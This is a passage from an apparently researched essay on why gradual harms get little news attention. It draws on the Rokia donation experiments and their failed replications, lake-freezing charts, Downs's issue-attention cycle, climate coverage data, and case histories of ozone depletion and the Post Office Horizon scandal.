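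In an experiment with 159 people, one group read a letter with a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and gave an average of $2.38. A second group read statistics about hunger and displacement in Africa, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi, and gave an average of $1.14. A third group read about Rokia and also saw the statistics, and gave $1.43, which was not significantly more than the second group gave.

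That last result suggests that statistics cancel the effect of one person's story, which would be a problem for the common kind of feature article that opens with such a story and then gives the national figures. In another of the experiments, Small and colleagues told half of the participants beforehand that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. This lesson narrowed the gap by reducing average donations to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics hardly changed ($1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it).

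The letters differed in more than whether they named a victim. Readers of Rokia's letter learned that their money would go to her and change her life, whereas a few dollars could make no visible difference to millions of hungry people in several countries. To get around this "drop in the bucket" explanation, Small and colleagues had people do arithmetic or describe their feelings before reading the letter. Doing arithmetic reduced donations to Rokia, but neither task affected donations in response to the statistics. The researchers concluded that sympathy, which calculation weakens, was an important part of the effect. They accepted that proportions also matter, since ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more concern than ten deaths in a country of many millions.

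They also described an earlier field experiment that is closer to the problem of slow harms. People were asked to help build a house for a needy family. Some read that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would select one later. People gave more if the family had already been selected, even though neither group learned who it was. Many victims of a slow harm will suffer in the future, and nobody can yet say who they will be. If the result held generally, these victims would be at a disadvantage even if every reader accepted the forecast.

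This finding may not hold generally. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia study, by Maier and colleagues, and classes it as a failure. In the first of the original experiments, whether people read about Rokia or the statistics accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations. Maier and colleagues estimated 0.0%, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

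Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 22 earlier experiments, in which the average correlation between identifying a victim and giving help had been only 0.05. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect, the correlation fell to 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the statistical method used in the reanalysis can pull estimates of real effects towards zero, so a result near zero does not prove there is no effect. This objection does not apply to the failed replication, and even the uncorrected correlation is very small.

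Other evidence is also discouraging. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam found that the effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study whose design a journal accepts before the results are known. One related technique, asking donors to think about helping one person before they decide how many to help, did hold up. *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* tested decisions about who should get vaccines. Identifying a single person had no effect or a negative one in two of its three experiments, although identifying the members of a group helped more consistently.

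Little of the effect remains. A name and a photograph may well help in some circumstances, but there is no good reason to expect them to double people's response, as they did in the original experiment. This weakens the argument that journalists prefer individuals to statistics because readers do. Galtung and Ruge's simpler explanation, that one interview is enough for a story about a person, does not require readers to care more about individuals. However, donating is different from reading. Someone might finish an article about Rokia, stop halfway through one about maize production, and give the same amount after either.

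### Making a gradual change visible

Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze often enough for residents to skate on it. A Princeton University student looking for local effects of climate change talked to long-term residents, searched old newspapers, and found that skating had declined sharply over the past century. The town had no dramatic floods or wildfires, but people missed the skating. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers who followed up on her observation describe how they tested whether people notice a gradual trend more easily through a lake that either freezes or doesn't.

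Researchers showed more than 700 people a chart of a fictional town's winters. Some saw the temperature each year, and others saw whether the lake had frozen. The two sets of data had equally strong trends. Compared with people who saw the temperatures, those who saw the freezing chart thought that climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more. The researchers got similar results with real data.

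The difference in perceived impact was moderate, at 0.4 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 61% chance that a random person who saw the freezing chart would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the temperature chart. The chance would be 50% if the charts had worked equally well.

In another experiment with about 400 people, those who saw the freezing chart were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it happened. The researchers call this shift an illusion because the underlying change was gradual. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) nevertheless recommends the approach for improving communication while remaining scientifically accurate.

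Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a town's average winter temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and its lake freezes unless the winter is more than 1.5°C warmer than the old norm. At first the lake freezes in about 84% of winters. After the climate has gradually warmed by 3°C, it freezes in about 16%. That is a real change in residents' lives, and a chart that shows it is accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that something happened in one particular year.

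A journalist could do the same for the river by marking each year in which enough fish returned to open the fishing season. This would give a slow harm some of the suddenness that makes a story newsworthy, without waiting for a mass die-off. But a yes-or-no measure is informative only while the answer is changing. The chart would show no change during the early years of decline, when the season still opened every spring, or after the season had closed for good, even if the last fish were disappearing.

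This experiment is the most encouraging one for reporting on slow harms, because it changed only how people saw a trend and still affected how serious they thought it was. But the participants had agreed to look at a chart and had no other news to distract them. The researchers measured what people perceived and left the question of whether perception leads to action for future work. They also did not test whether an editor would publish the chart or whether anyone would click on it.

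None of these experiments followed the same readers through a harm that unfolded over years. A chart of a frozen lake might work the first time and bore people by its tenth annual appearance. Upworthy's records cover more than two years of headlines and give a hint of how quickly novelty can wear off. Robertson and colleagues found that the odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation increase in the site's age, but rose by only 1.5% for each standard deviation increase in negative language. They suggest that clickbait worked best when it was new. However, the decline was not part of a randomised comparison, and Upworthy's audience, its stories and the rest of the internet were all changing over the same period.

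## How attention to problems has moved over time

Testing Downs's issue-attention cycle requires a longer record than Upworthy's two years of headlines. Ideally, the record would cover several decades and track both the size of a problem and the attention it received, so that researchers could distinguish a loss of interest from a fall in harm. Researchers have had to rely on counts of government agencies, newspaper articles, minutes of airtime and hashtags. Most of these measure what governments or journalists did rather than what the public was thinking about.

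### Federal agencies since 1933

Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* covers 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, coded from the US Government Manual, an official directory. Each change created, closed or replaced an organisation, and nearly half were replacements.

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture, commerce and public works were busiest in the 1930s, defence and housing in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and health, energy and justice in the 1970s. The different timing fits Downs's idea that problems take turns getting attention. But several peaks have obvious causes outside public opinion, such as the Depression, the Second World War or the energy crisis of the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood accepted that such events don't go through the cycle as Downs described it,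 because a world war does not end when people lose interest.

Peters and Hogwood found that activity was 66% higher after a peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that a problem gets more effort after its cycle than before. An agency has staff and clients who will defend it when the public has moved on. However, Peters and Hogwood could make the comparison only for policy areas that peaked in the middle of the period, and they based it on just five.

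The comparison also has a flaw. Their "1930s" begin in March 1933 and last less than seven years, while their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982 and last twelve and a half. Counts by decade therefore understate activity at the start of the period and overstate it at the end. Dividing the same counts by the number of years gives these rates for the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s:

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes a year before the peak | Changes a year in the peak decade | Changes a year after the peak |
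|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Activity was higher after the peak in three areas and lower in two. Peters and Hogwood's five areas included education, although by their count it was busiest in the 1970s, and left out housing. That selection makes the result look better for Downs. Defence shows the largest rise, but the original problem persisted because of the Cold War. These records give only modest support to Downs's claim about what remains after attention fades, though he may still be right.

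Counting agencies by decade is also a coarse way to measure public attention. Peters and Hogwood compared these counts with 79 Gallup polls that asked about the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity and public attention peaked in the same decade, and in four, activity peaked in the decade after. A peak one decade later could mean a delay of a few months, from late 1969 to early 1970, or of nearly twenty years, from 1960 to 1979. Public interest could also rise and collapse three times within one decade, and a table organised by decade would not show it. A government can also change policy without reorganising anything, as when the Army Corps of Engineers took on environmental aims.

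### Environmental coverage over the decades

Researchers can count news coverage by the month, which makes it better suited to finding cycles. *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World* (Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer, 2013) covers 152,125 articles that mentioned climate change, published between 1996 and 2010 in 37 leading newspapers from 27 countries. The researchers divided each newspaper's monthly count by its total number of articles that month, so that a shrinking newspaper would not appear to be giving climate change less attention.

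In the 1990s, at most about 0.2% of articles in most countries mentioned climate change. Coverage jumped in late 2006 and early 2007 and stayed clearly higher until the end of 2009. It grew four- to eightfold in most countries between the late 1990s and the late 2000s, but sixteenfold in Indonesia and less than threefold in India. Coverage also had short peaks, many during United Nations climate summits. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that attention had fluctuated and also moved to a new level. They saw signs of a decline after 2009.

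Other long-term data show a similar pattern. Barkemeyer and Holt (2011), in *Media coverage of sustainable development issues*, found a clear upward trend in coverage across 112 newspapers. *Communication, socialization, and ITC. The psychosocial construction of sustainability* describes two Spanish newspapers whose environmental coverage roughly doubled from the 1990s to the 2000s, with surges at events such as the *Prestige* oil spill.

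The results for the United States conflict. According to *Learning from climate change news*, which summarises Barkemeyer and Holt, the American trend was downward between 1990 and 2008. Schmidt and colleagues found an increase in every country they studied, including the United States. Both could be right, since the periods differ and Barkemeyer and Holt averaged the number of hits in each newspaper. A shrinking newspaper can publish fewer articles about the climate while giving them a larger share of its pages.

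The record for Swedish public television is longer, running from 1961 to 2010. The University of Gothenburg's *Spirals of Attention. Environmental Journalism in the Swedish News Media* finds that the environment became an established subject at the beginning of the 1970s. Over the fifty years, when the main news programme ran many more stories about one kind of environmental problem, it tended to run more about other kinds too. Environmental problems may therefore compete for space, as Hilgartner and Bosk describe, less with each other than with other subjects, such as elections. If so, a chemical spill elsewhere could help the river get into the news. But the correlation might also have come from something that raised all environmental coverage at once, such as the appointment of an environment reporter.

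Downs wrote about Americans, and his cycle may partly reflect how American journalists work. Researchers who compared newspaper coverage of global warming in France and the United States between 1987 and 1997 found the cycle in the American papers, but much less visibly in the French ones. French coverage depended more on events and international relations, while American reporters emphasised conflicts between scientists and politicians. Both countries faced the same global problem, so the problem alone cannot explain how coverage rose and fell.

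### The decline since 2021

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have tracked climate coverage around the world since 2004 and now monitor 131 sources in 59 countries. According to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming in 2025*, coverage peaked in 2021 and had fallen 38% by 2025. It fell 14% in 2025 alone, even though the climate problem was not easing. CU Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026) describes that year as the third warmest on record.

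Even so, 2025 ranked tenth for coverage among the 22 years in the record. The nine years with more coverage were in two periods, 2007 to 2009 and 2019 to 2024. Coverage in 2025 was still higher than in any year of the lull from 2010 to 2018, so it had not yet fallen as far as it did after the first period.

Newspaper coverage of climate change may fall to less than half its 2021 level in 2026. The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *MeCCO Monthly Summaries* report that coverage in the first eight months of 2026 was 25% lower than in the same months of 2025. Coverage in 2025 was 62% of its 2021 level, so a 25% fall over the whole year would bring it to about 47%. But August 2026 was only 2% below August 2025, so the decline may be levelling off. American broadcast networks cut back faster than newspapers did. Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change* counted 505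 minutes of climate coverage in 2025, down from 771 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in both 2021 and 2022.

Downs would probably blame discouragement. The journalist Chris Mooney, whom the Media and Climate Change Observatory quotes, also suspected fatigue after years without significant progress. He noticed that the five leading US newspapers published only 362 climate articles in November 2025, despite a UN climate conference that month. He also pointed out that the Trump administration had sent nobody to the conference, which left American reporters with fewer stories to write.

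The decline has other possible explanations besides reader fatigue. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) describes a wave of layoffs that has raised doubts about the future of climate reporting as a specialism. In Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, James Painter of the Reuters Institute attributed the British drop to "the news agenda more than anything". He also warned that many British articles about "Net Zero" policy never mention "climate change" or "global warming", so a keyword search misses them. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect a change in vocabulary.

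There is little sign that the public stopped worrying about climate change before coverage declined. Puel (2026), in *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent ailleurs*, describes worry rising as coverage fell. Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025) found that views and engagement in eight countries had stagnated. These findings are closer to measures of concern than of attention, but they are still a reason not to treat article counts as a measure of public interest.

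French television and radio have moved in the opposite direction. Observatoire des Médias sur l'Écologie's *Bilan du premier semestre 2026* (2026) reports that environmental issues took up 3.9% of news content in the first half of 2024, 4.9% a year later and 5.3% in the first half of 2026. But the share varied widely within the first half of 2026, falling to 2.8% in March, the lowest since measurements began in 2023, and then reaching a record 19% in the week of 22 June, during a heatwave. During the municipal election campaign, coverage was about a quarter below the 2025 average, as Hilgartner and Bosk would expect.

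The rise in French coverage does not necessarily mean that slow harms are getting more attention. The share of segments that mentioned causes such as fossil fuels fell from 14% in the first heatwave of 2026 to 7% in the second. If heatwaves become more frequent, average coverage can keep rising while journalists say less about the gradual process behind them.

### Media storms

The French heatwave coverage shows how much of a yearly total can come from a few weeks. *Two faces of media attention* (Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave, 2014) compared media storms, which had to last at least a week, with ordinary coverage in American and Belgian news. Ordinary coverage of a subject tends to stay almost flat and then jump briefly. During a storm, coverage stays high and changes less abruptly, but a few issues take up more of the news. The pattern was similar in both countries, despite their very different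 media.

*When it Rains, it Pours* distinguishes storms from two related ideas. In a news wave, coverage increases relative to the number of events. In a media hype, that increase happens because each outlet's stories prompt more stories. The definition of a storm refers only to the pattern of coverage, so a researcher can identify one without first deciding what caused it. Downs's stages, by contrast, include explanations, and a count of articles cannot show whether those explanations are correct.

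American coverage of deadly force by the police shows how media storms can play out over a longer period. In the decade before 2014, *The New York Times* published just over 100 articles a year on the subject. It published 179 in August 2014, when a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown, and 705 over that year. Coverage stayed high for a couple of years and then returned to its earlier level. In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, the paper published 860 articles, out of 1,525 for the year. The police killed more than 1,000 people every year, including years when coverage was low.

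Coverage in this record peaked twice, but the level outside those peaks did not rise, which counts against Downs's claim that a problem keeps more attention after its cycle than it had before. However, the second peak was much larger than the first, so something may have remained that an article count does not measure, such as campaign groups that were ready to respond.

Media storms in the *Times* last about sixteen days on average. Someone who looks at only a month of data could easily mistake the end of a storm for a decline in public interest in a problem, when it may only be the end of one story about it.

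### Whether attention moves on faster

If public attention now moves on more quickly, slow harms are at a greater disadvantage than they were when Downs wrote. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) looked for such a change in about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag that reached the global top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. The most popular hashtags peaked at about the same level as before, but they rose and fell more steeply.

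Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found increasingly steep rises and falls in Google searches, Reddit comments, four decades of cinema ticket sales and the use of phrases in a century of books. Citations of scientific papers and visits to Wikipedia pages had hardly sped up. They suggest that popularity matters less in these "knowledge-based systems". The experts who are alarmed during the pre-problem stage may therefore be as patient as ever, even if everyone else has become less patient.

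To explain the acceleration, they built a mathematical model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention. A topic grows because people imitate each other. It stops growing as people get bored with it, and newer topics then take its place. For a single topic with no competitors, and a public that never forgets what it has already seen, the model has an exact solution:

- Peak attention = K*p* / 2*c*
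- Total attention = 2K / *c*

Here *p* is the rate at which people produce content, *c* is the rate at which they consume it, and K sets how much attention is available. The time the topic takes to rise and fall is proportional to 1/*p*. If people produce and consume content twice as fast, the peak is as high as before, but the topic rises and falls in half the time and gets half the total attention.

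Hashtags are very different from social problems, and three years of Twitter data are too few to show much of a trend. The rises in climate coverage that lasted for years also suggest that a subject can stay in the news while individual stories about it come and go faster. But the model produces a rise and fall in attention without anybody learning what a solution would cost, so a curve with that shape is no evidence for Downs's third stage.

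### What could count against the cycle

Critics have complained that Downs's model has too many stages, and researchers who apply it often change the number. *Constructing climate change* uses the cycle to discuss a decade of American newspaper coverage but describes three phases. *Attention to climate change in British newspapers in three attention cycles (1997-2017)* (Saunders, Grasso and Hedges, 2018) divides twenty years of coverage into three cycles. Downs gave no durations, so his model can't be used to tell whether a dip in coverage is the end of one cycle or a pause within it.

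Later writers have loosened the model further. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* notes that timelines vary, that some issues go through the second and third stages several times before interest wanes, and that some researchers now prefer to speak of dynamics rather than finite cycles. On that view, a broad subject such as climate change can stay on the public agenda indefinitely. The looser model is probably more accurate, but it loses much of what made the original claim interesting. The whale did not set off an issue-attention cycle in the news, but this does not refute Downs, who allowed for problems that never leave the pre-problem stage.

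The same data can fit a rival theory. Barkemeyer and Holt asked whether attention in their newspapers followed cycles or punctuated equilibrium, which Baumgartner and Jones described as long periods of calm broken by sudden change. According to *Learning from climate change news*, both models helped to interpret the rises and falls in attention.

In *Correlation, Speculation and the Periodicity of Environmental Journalism*, published on Last Word on Nothing, a journalist counted *New York Times* articles tagged "environment" from 1970 to 2012. He found six main peaks, seven to ten years apart, and a lasting increase at the start of the 1980s. As a joke, he also showed that several of the peaks coincided with peaks in sunspots.

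Ups and downs in yearly coverage are not enough to confirm a theory, because even random numbers produce peaks. If yearly counts were independent random numbers, each year would have a one-in-three chance of being higher than both its neighbours, since any of the three is equally likely to be the highest. A 43-year record would contain about fourteen such peaks, though real coverage is less erratic because one year resembles the next.

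Downs's model would be much easier to test if researchers decided in advance which problems meet his three conditions, how large a rise in attention counts as discovery, and how soon attention should fall. If they picked twenty such problems and found that most kept at least half of their peak attention for twenty years while the harm continued, that would be strong evidence against the model. A single exception would not be strong evidence, because Downs never said that every problem follows the cycle.

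Climate change shows why researchers have to decide whether an issue meets Downs's conditions before they look at its coverage. Coverage of climate change has reached a high level twice and was still fairly high in 2025, which seems to count against a theory of gradual decline. A defender of Downs could reply that climate change threatens almost everyone and so never met his first condition, that a minority suffers much more than the majority. A critic could answer that it does meet the condition because it harms poor countries most. Once they have seen the coverage data, each can defend the classification that suits their view.

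Researchers would also have to measure the harm. In American states, public concern about the environment appears to have fallen when new policies came with real reductions in water pollution. Losing interest in a river because it is cleaner is sensible, and differs from the loss of interest Downs warned about.

His explanation for the decline needs a separate test, because counts of agencies, articles and hashtags cannot settle it, however many decades they cover. If he is right, people should come to expect a solution to require more sacrifice from them before their attention falls. A monthly poll could ask the same people which problems they consider most important and what they would have to give up to solve each one. If attention usually fell first, or fell just as far among people who thought a solution would require little sacrifice, boredom or competing news would be a better explanation.

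## How some slow harms became news

Counts of articles show when attention to a problem rose, but not how it left Downs's pre-problem stage. Case histories can show that, with names and dates. Ozone depletion and the British Post Office's faulty accounting software both got little national coverage for long periods before they became famous. Climate change has also become a major subject, but biodiversity loss, which is just as gradual, has had much less coverage.

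### Focusing events

A slow harm often gets wide coverage because of a sudden event, which political scientists call a focusing event. John Kingdon's work on how problems reach the policy agenda popularized the term. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In a later paper, Birkland suggests that a focusing event makes a problem less ambiguous, which gives campaigners better arguments. Galtung and Ruge thought that ambiguity kept events out of the news, so a focusing event may help a slow harm get coverage both by giving reporters a date and by making the harm easier to explain.

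Some disasters change policy much more than others. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the Alaskan coast, and Birkland found that outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, but politicians were also already polarised over nuclear power, so it is hard to tell how much the lack of visible damage mattered.

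Events can also change whose account of a problem gets into the news. In *The Politics of Force*, Lawrence (2022) analysed more than 500 incidents of police using force that *The New York Times* or the *Los Angeles Times* covered between 1985 and 1994. She contrasts institutionally driven news, in which officials define the problem, with event-driven news, in which a dramatic incident leads reporters to look for other explanations. The police defined most of the incidents. But after a bystander filmed Los Angeles officers beating Rodney King in 1991, according to Lawrence, the coverage gave marginalised groups a rare chance to put their own case.

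An event can also narrow a debate, as the morning of dead fish would for the river. If reporters treat a beating as the work of a few bad officers, coverage may end with the officers' trial. The legislation that followed the *Exxon Valdez* wreck dealt with spills. Oil also drips from cars and washes off roads into the sea, but a shipwreck gives reporters no reason to write about this runoff.

*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. Neither of the first two cases below had such an event at the decisive moment. A map of the Antarctic and a television drama caught the public's attention, but neither caused any harm.

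### Ozone depletion

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. In 1973 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that CFCs would last 50 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that sunlight would eventually break them apart at high altitude. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Rowland and Molina were predicting damage that nobody had yet observed.

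Rowland (1987) recalled that his and Molina's first paper on the subject, published in *Nature* in 1974, passed almost unnoticed. That September the American Chemical Society organised a press conference about the work, which brought extensive national coverage. By late October the National Academy of Sciences had hastily convened a panel to judge how urgent the problem was. The ozone layer had hardly changed since the paper came out, so the press conference probably accounted for much of the increase in attention. But Rowland and Molina had also written a 150-page report by then, which gave reporters more to work with. The subject was not entirely new either, since Americans had argued about ozone in the early 1970s during a debate over supersonic airliners, according to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*.

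The coverage reached ordinary consumers because it concerned the aerosol sprays in their bathrooms. *Business Week* ran "Why aerosols are under attack" in February 1975, one of several articles listed in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Case Studies in Earth & Environmental Science Journalism*. Some people boycotted CFC sprays. CFC releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The American government began phasing out CFCs in most spray products in October 1978. All this happened several years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer.

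The ban required little of the public. The EPA said in its announcement that consumers might not notice any difference, because many manufacturers had already switched to other gases or to pumps. It postponed deciding whether to control CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, where they were harder to replace. Coverage then became sparse. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that *The New York Times* published about 20 stories on ozone depletion in 1982, and that ten leading newspapers together published fewer than that in every other year between 1977 and 1985. Downs's cycle could explain the decline, but readers may also have thought that the ban had solved the problem, as Boydstun would expect.

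Officials kept working on ozone during the lull. The United Nations Environment Programme had gathered scientists and lawyers to prepare an agreement, and in March 1985 twenty countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, which promised "appropriate measures" without specifying them. Howland (2006), in *Good press, bad press*, quotes the American negotiator Richard Benedick, who considered the convention the first international effort to deal with an environmental danger before it erupted. Two months after the signing, the British scientist Joe Farman and his colleagues published their discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica.

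The delay in discovering the loss was mostly scientific. In October 1983, ozone at Halley, a British station in Antarctica, fell below 200 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead) for the first time. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, corrects the popular story that NASA's computers had simply thrown such readings away. The software flagged values below 180 units as unreliable, and in 1984 NASA scientists noticed how many values it had flagged. They checked these against readings from the South Pole station, which reported about 300 units because its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. The NASA team had a map of the loss by the end of 1984, but Farman published first, in May 1985. About nineteen months passed between the low readings at Halley and their publication, and another six before *The New York Times* covered the story.

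That article, on 7 November 1985, included a NASA map and was the first public use of the word "hole", according to Gavin. It ran on page B21, but the image soon spread through newspapers and television. Farman's evidence had been graphs of October ozone at one station, which *A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017) reproduces. The map showed the same kind of evidence as an object with an edge, much as the chart of the frozen lake presented a warming trend as a yes-or-no question. The edge is partly conventional, since scientists usually draw it at 220 Dobson units. The hole also opens every September and October, so reporters can return to it each year.

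The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987. It required countries to halve CFC production by 1998, and in 1990 its members agreed on a complete ban by 2000. How much the image contributed is less clear. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023) argues that the pictures played a significant role, although the negotiators said they had deliberately ignored the hole because no theory could yet explain it. They would not have wanted to seem swayed by a picture, which gave them an obvious reason to say this. But public concern also seems to have been limited. In an American poll taken a few months after the signing, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth.

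Industry had meanwhile become less opposed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified a replacement in 1976 and came out in favour of international controls in October 1986. The hole most likely strengthened a treaty that officials were already negotiating and that industry could accept. Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* quotes Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, who thought that the public wanted action because the hole sounded threatening and was linked to cancer, and because fixing it did not require a radical change in anyone's way of life. In Downs's terms, the ozone problem hardly had a third stage, because consumers gave up so little.

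The image also misled people. Ozone was thinning by about 4% a decade over the middle latitudes, where most of the people at risk of skin cancer live, but the famous picture showed Antarctica. Meira Cartea reports in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* that eight in ten Spaniards think the hole is the main physical cause of climate change, a belief science has never supported.

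### The Post Office's accounting software

In 1999 the British Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as self-employed businesspeople, had to cover any shortfall Horizon showed. The software was faulty and many of the shortfalls did not exist, but prosecutions for theft and false accounting continued until 2015. Durham University's *Meet the Durham alumna who broke the Post Office story* (2024) reports 983 prosecutions. The body that reviews miscarriages of justice considers the case the biggest single series of wrongful convictions in British legal history.

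Horizon differs from ozone depletion because each prosecution was a sudden event with a named defendant. The harm was slow only when viewed across all the cases. A reporter at any one trial would have seen a story about a dishonest subpostmaster. Someone had to put the cases together to see the scandal, and the Post Office told subpostmasters who complained that nobody else was having trouble.

Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999* reports a warning made the year the system arrived. Tobitt (2024), in *Attention to Post Office Horizon IT scandal*, describes how the story reached the press. In 2004 a subpostmaster called Alan Bates contacted Tony Collins of *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine. Collins was interested but could do little with a single source. Four years later a second subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, got in touch, and the magazine began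 to investigate.

*Bankruptcy, prosecution and disrupted livelihoods* (Thomson, 2009) told the stories of seven subpostmasters. It opened with Castleton, who had gone bankrupt after the Post Office demanded £27,000 that he insisted he did not owe. He could not get a mortgage and worked more than 100 hours a week. The article included named victims, a powerful institution and terrible consequences, so it should have scored highly on Galtung and Ruge's factors. Yet Thomson later said that it "really did go out to a clanging silence". BBC journalists in Wales did follow it up, partly because they recognised a local councillor among the seven.

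Karl Flinders, who took over the story at *Computer Weekly*, thought national news organisations found it risky and "a bit boring". The Post Office worked hard to make the story look risky. Eleven days after Thomson's article, the Post Office (2009) assured an MP that Horizon had proved "very robust". In 2015 it threatened to sue the BBC's *Panorama* programme and gave BBC editors false information, which delayed the broadcast by several weeks. It also used the courts to discourage its subpostmasters. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*, the Post Office spent over £300,000 defeating Castleton, more than eleven times the sum in dispute. After a court convicted another subpostmaster, Seema Misra, a senior Post Office lawyer wrote that the result would stop others joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

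Journalists kept covering the story anyway. *Computer Weekly* published 70 stories by the end of 2018, or about seven a year. The freelance broadcaster Nick Wallis took up the subject after hearing from a taxi driver whose wife had been convicted, and *Private Eye*, the *Daily Mail* and others ran investigations. The articles helped the victims find one another. One subpostmaster learned that he was not alone when a customer put a copy of the magazine on his counter.

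Wide national coverage came in 2018, when a group of subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court. *Computer Weekly* published about 280 stories over the next five years. A trial gives reporters a date, documents and two opposing sides. In Britain, fair and accurate reports of open court proceedings are also largely safe from libel claims. Even so, Wallis did not expect an editor to send him to court every day, so he raised more than £9,000 from the public to attend.

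Then, from New Year's Day 2024, the commercial channel ITV broadcast a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. A petition to strip Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, of an honour had stayed at about 4,000 signatures for much of the previous three years. A week after the first episode it passed one million. Wallis, a consultant on the series, said in CA magazine's *‘It has to become harder to do the wrong thing’* that nobody had expected such a reaction. The courts had overturned 93 convictions before the drama, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more at once.

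The essential facts had been public for years. The High Court had ruled against the Post Office in 2019, a public inquiry had started in 2020, and the Court of Appeal had quashed 39 convictions on one day in April 2021. No new evidence accounts for how much faster politicians moved in January 2024, so the drama very probably caused the change. But without the victims' campaign, the reporting and the judgments, the writers would have had much less to dramatise, and ministers could more easily have dismissed the drama as fiction.

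Named victims cannot fully explain the drama's effect, because Thomson's article had them too. ITV had a much larger audience, which followed the same people for four episodes. Wallis contrasted this with the 2021 appeal judgment, which many people would have heard about in the day's news without learning what the victims had been through.

The petition was about one executive's honour and did not address a less dramatic cause of the scandal, the rule that English courts presume a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. But the attention also led people to ask about Capture, an older Post Office system from the 1990s. The MP Kevan Jones told Computer Weekly that at least 1,000 people might have had losses because of it.

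Even enormous attention did not resolve the Post Office scandal quickly. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* points out that the time since the magazine exposed the scandal is now longer than the period of the prosecutions. Some subpostmasters were still waiting to have their convictions overturned.

### Climate change and biodiversity

Climate change and biodiversity loss are easier to compare with each other than with Horizon, because both are gradual, global and largely invisible from day to day. *Our House Is Burning* (Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues, 2018) counted articles about each in twelve American, Canadian and British newspapers from 1991 to 2016. Coverage was about equal until 2000. Climate change received 3.3 times as much coverage as biodiversity over the whole period and about eight times as much in 2016, a gap that slowness alone can't explain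 because both harms are slow.

The amount of research does not explain the gap in coverage well either. The number of papers on climate change did not start to pull away from the number on biodiversity until 2006, several years after newspapers had begun to favour climate change. Climate coverage tended to rise along with research funding and publications, but biodiversity coverage was unrelated to either.

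Scheduled events could explain part of the gap. Legagneux and colleagues listed 66 events in advance, including conferences, major discoveries and disasters, and checked whether coverage peaked in the same months. Fourteen of the 17 climate peaks matched an event, compared with five of the 15 biodiversity peaks. Chance would be expected to produce at most three or four matches for each subject, because the events could cover no more than about a fifth of the 312 months. The climate result is far above that and the biodiversity result is not, although the researchers confirmed that articles from the matching months mentioned the events.

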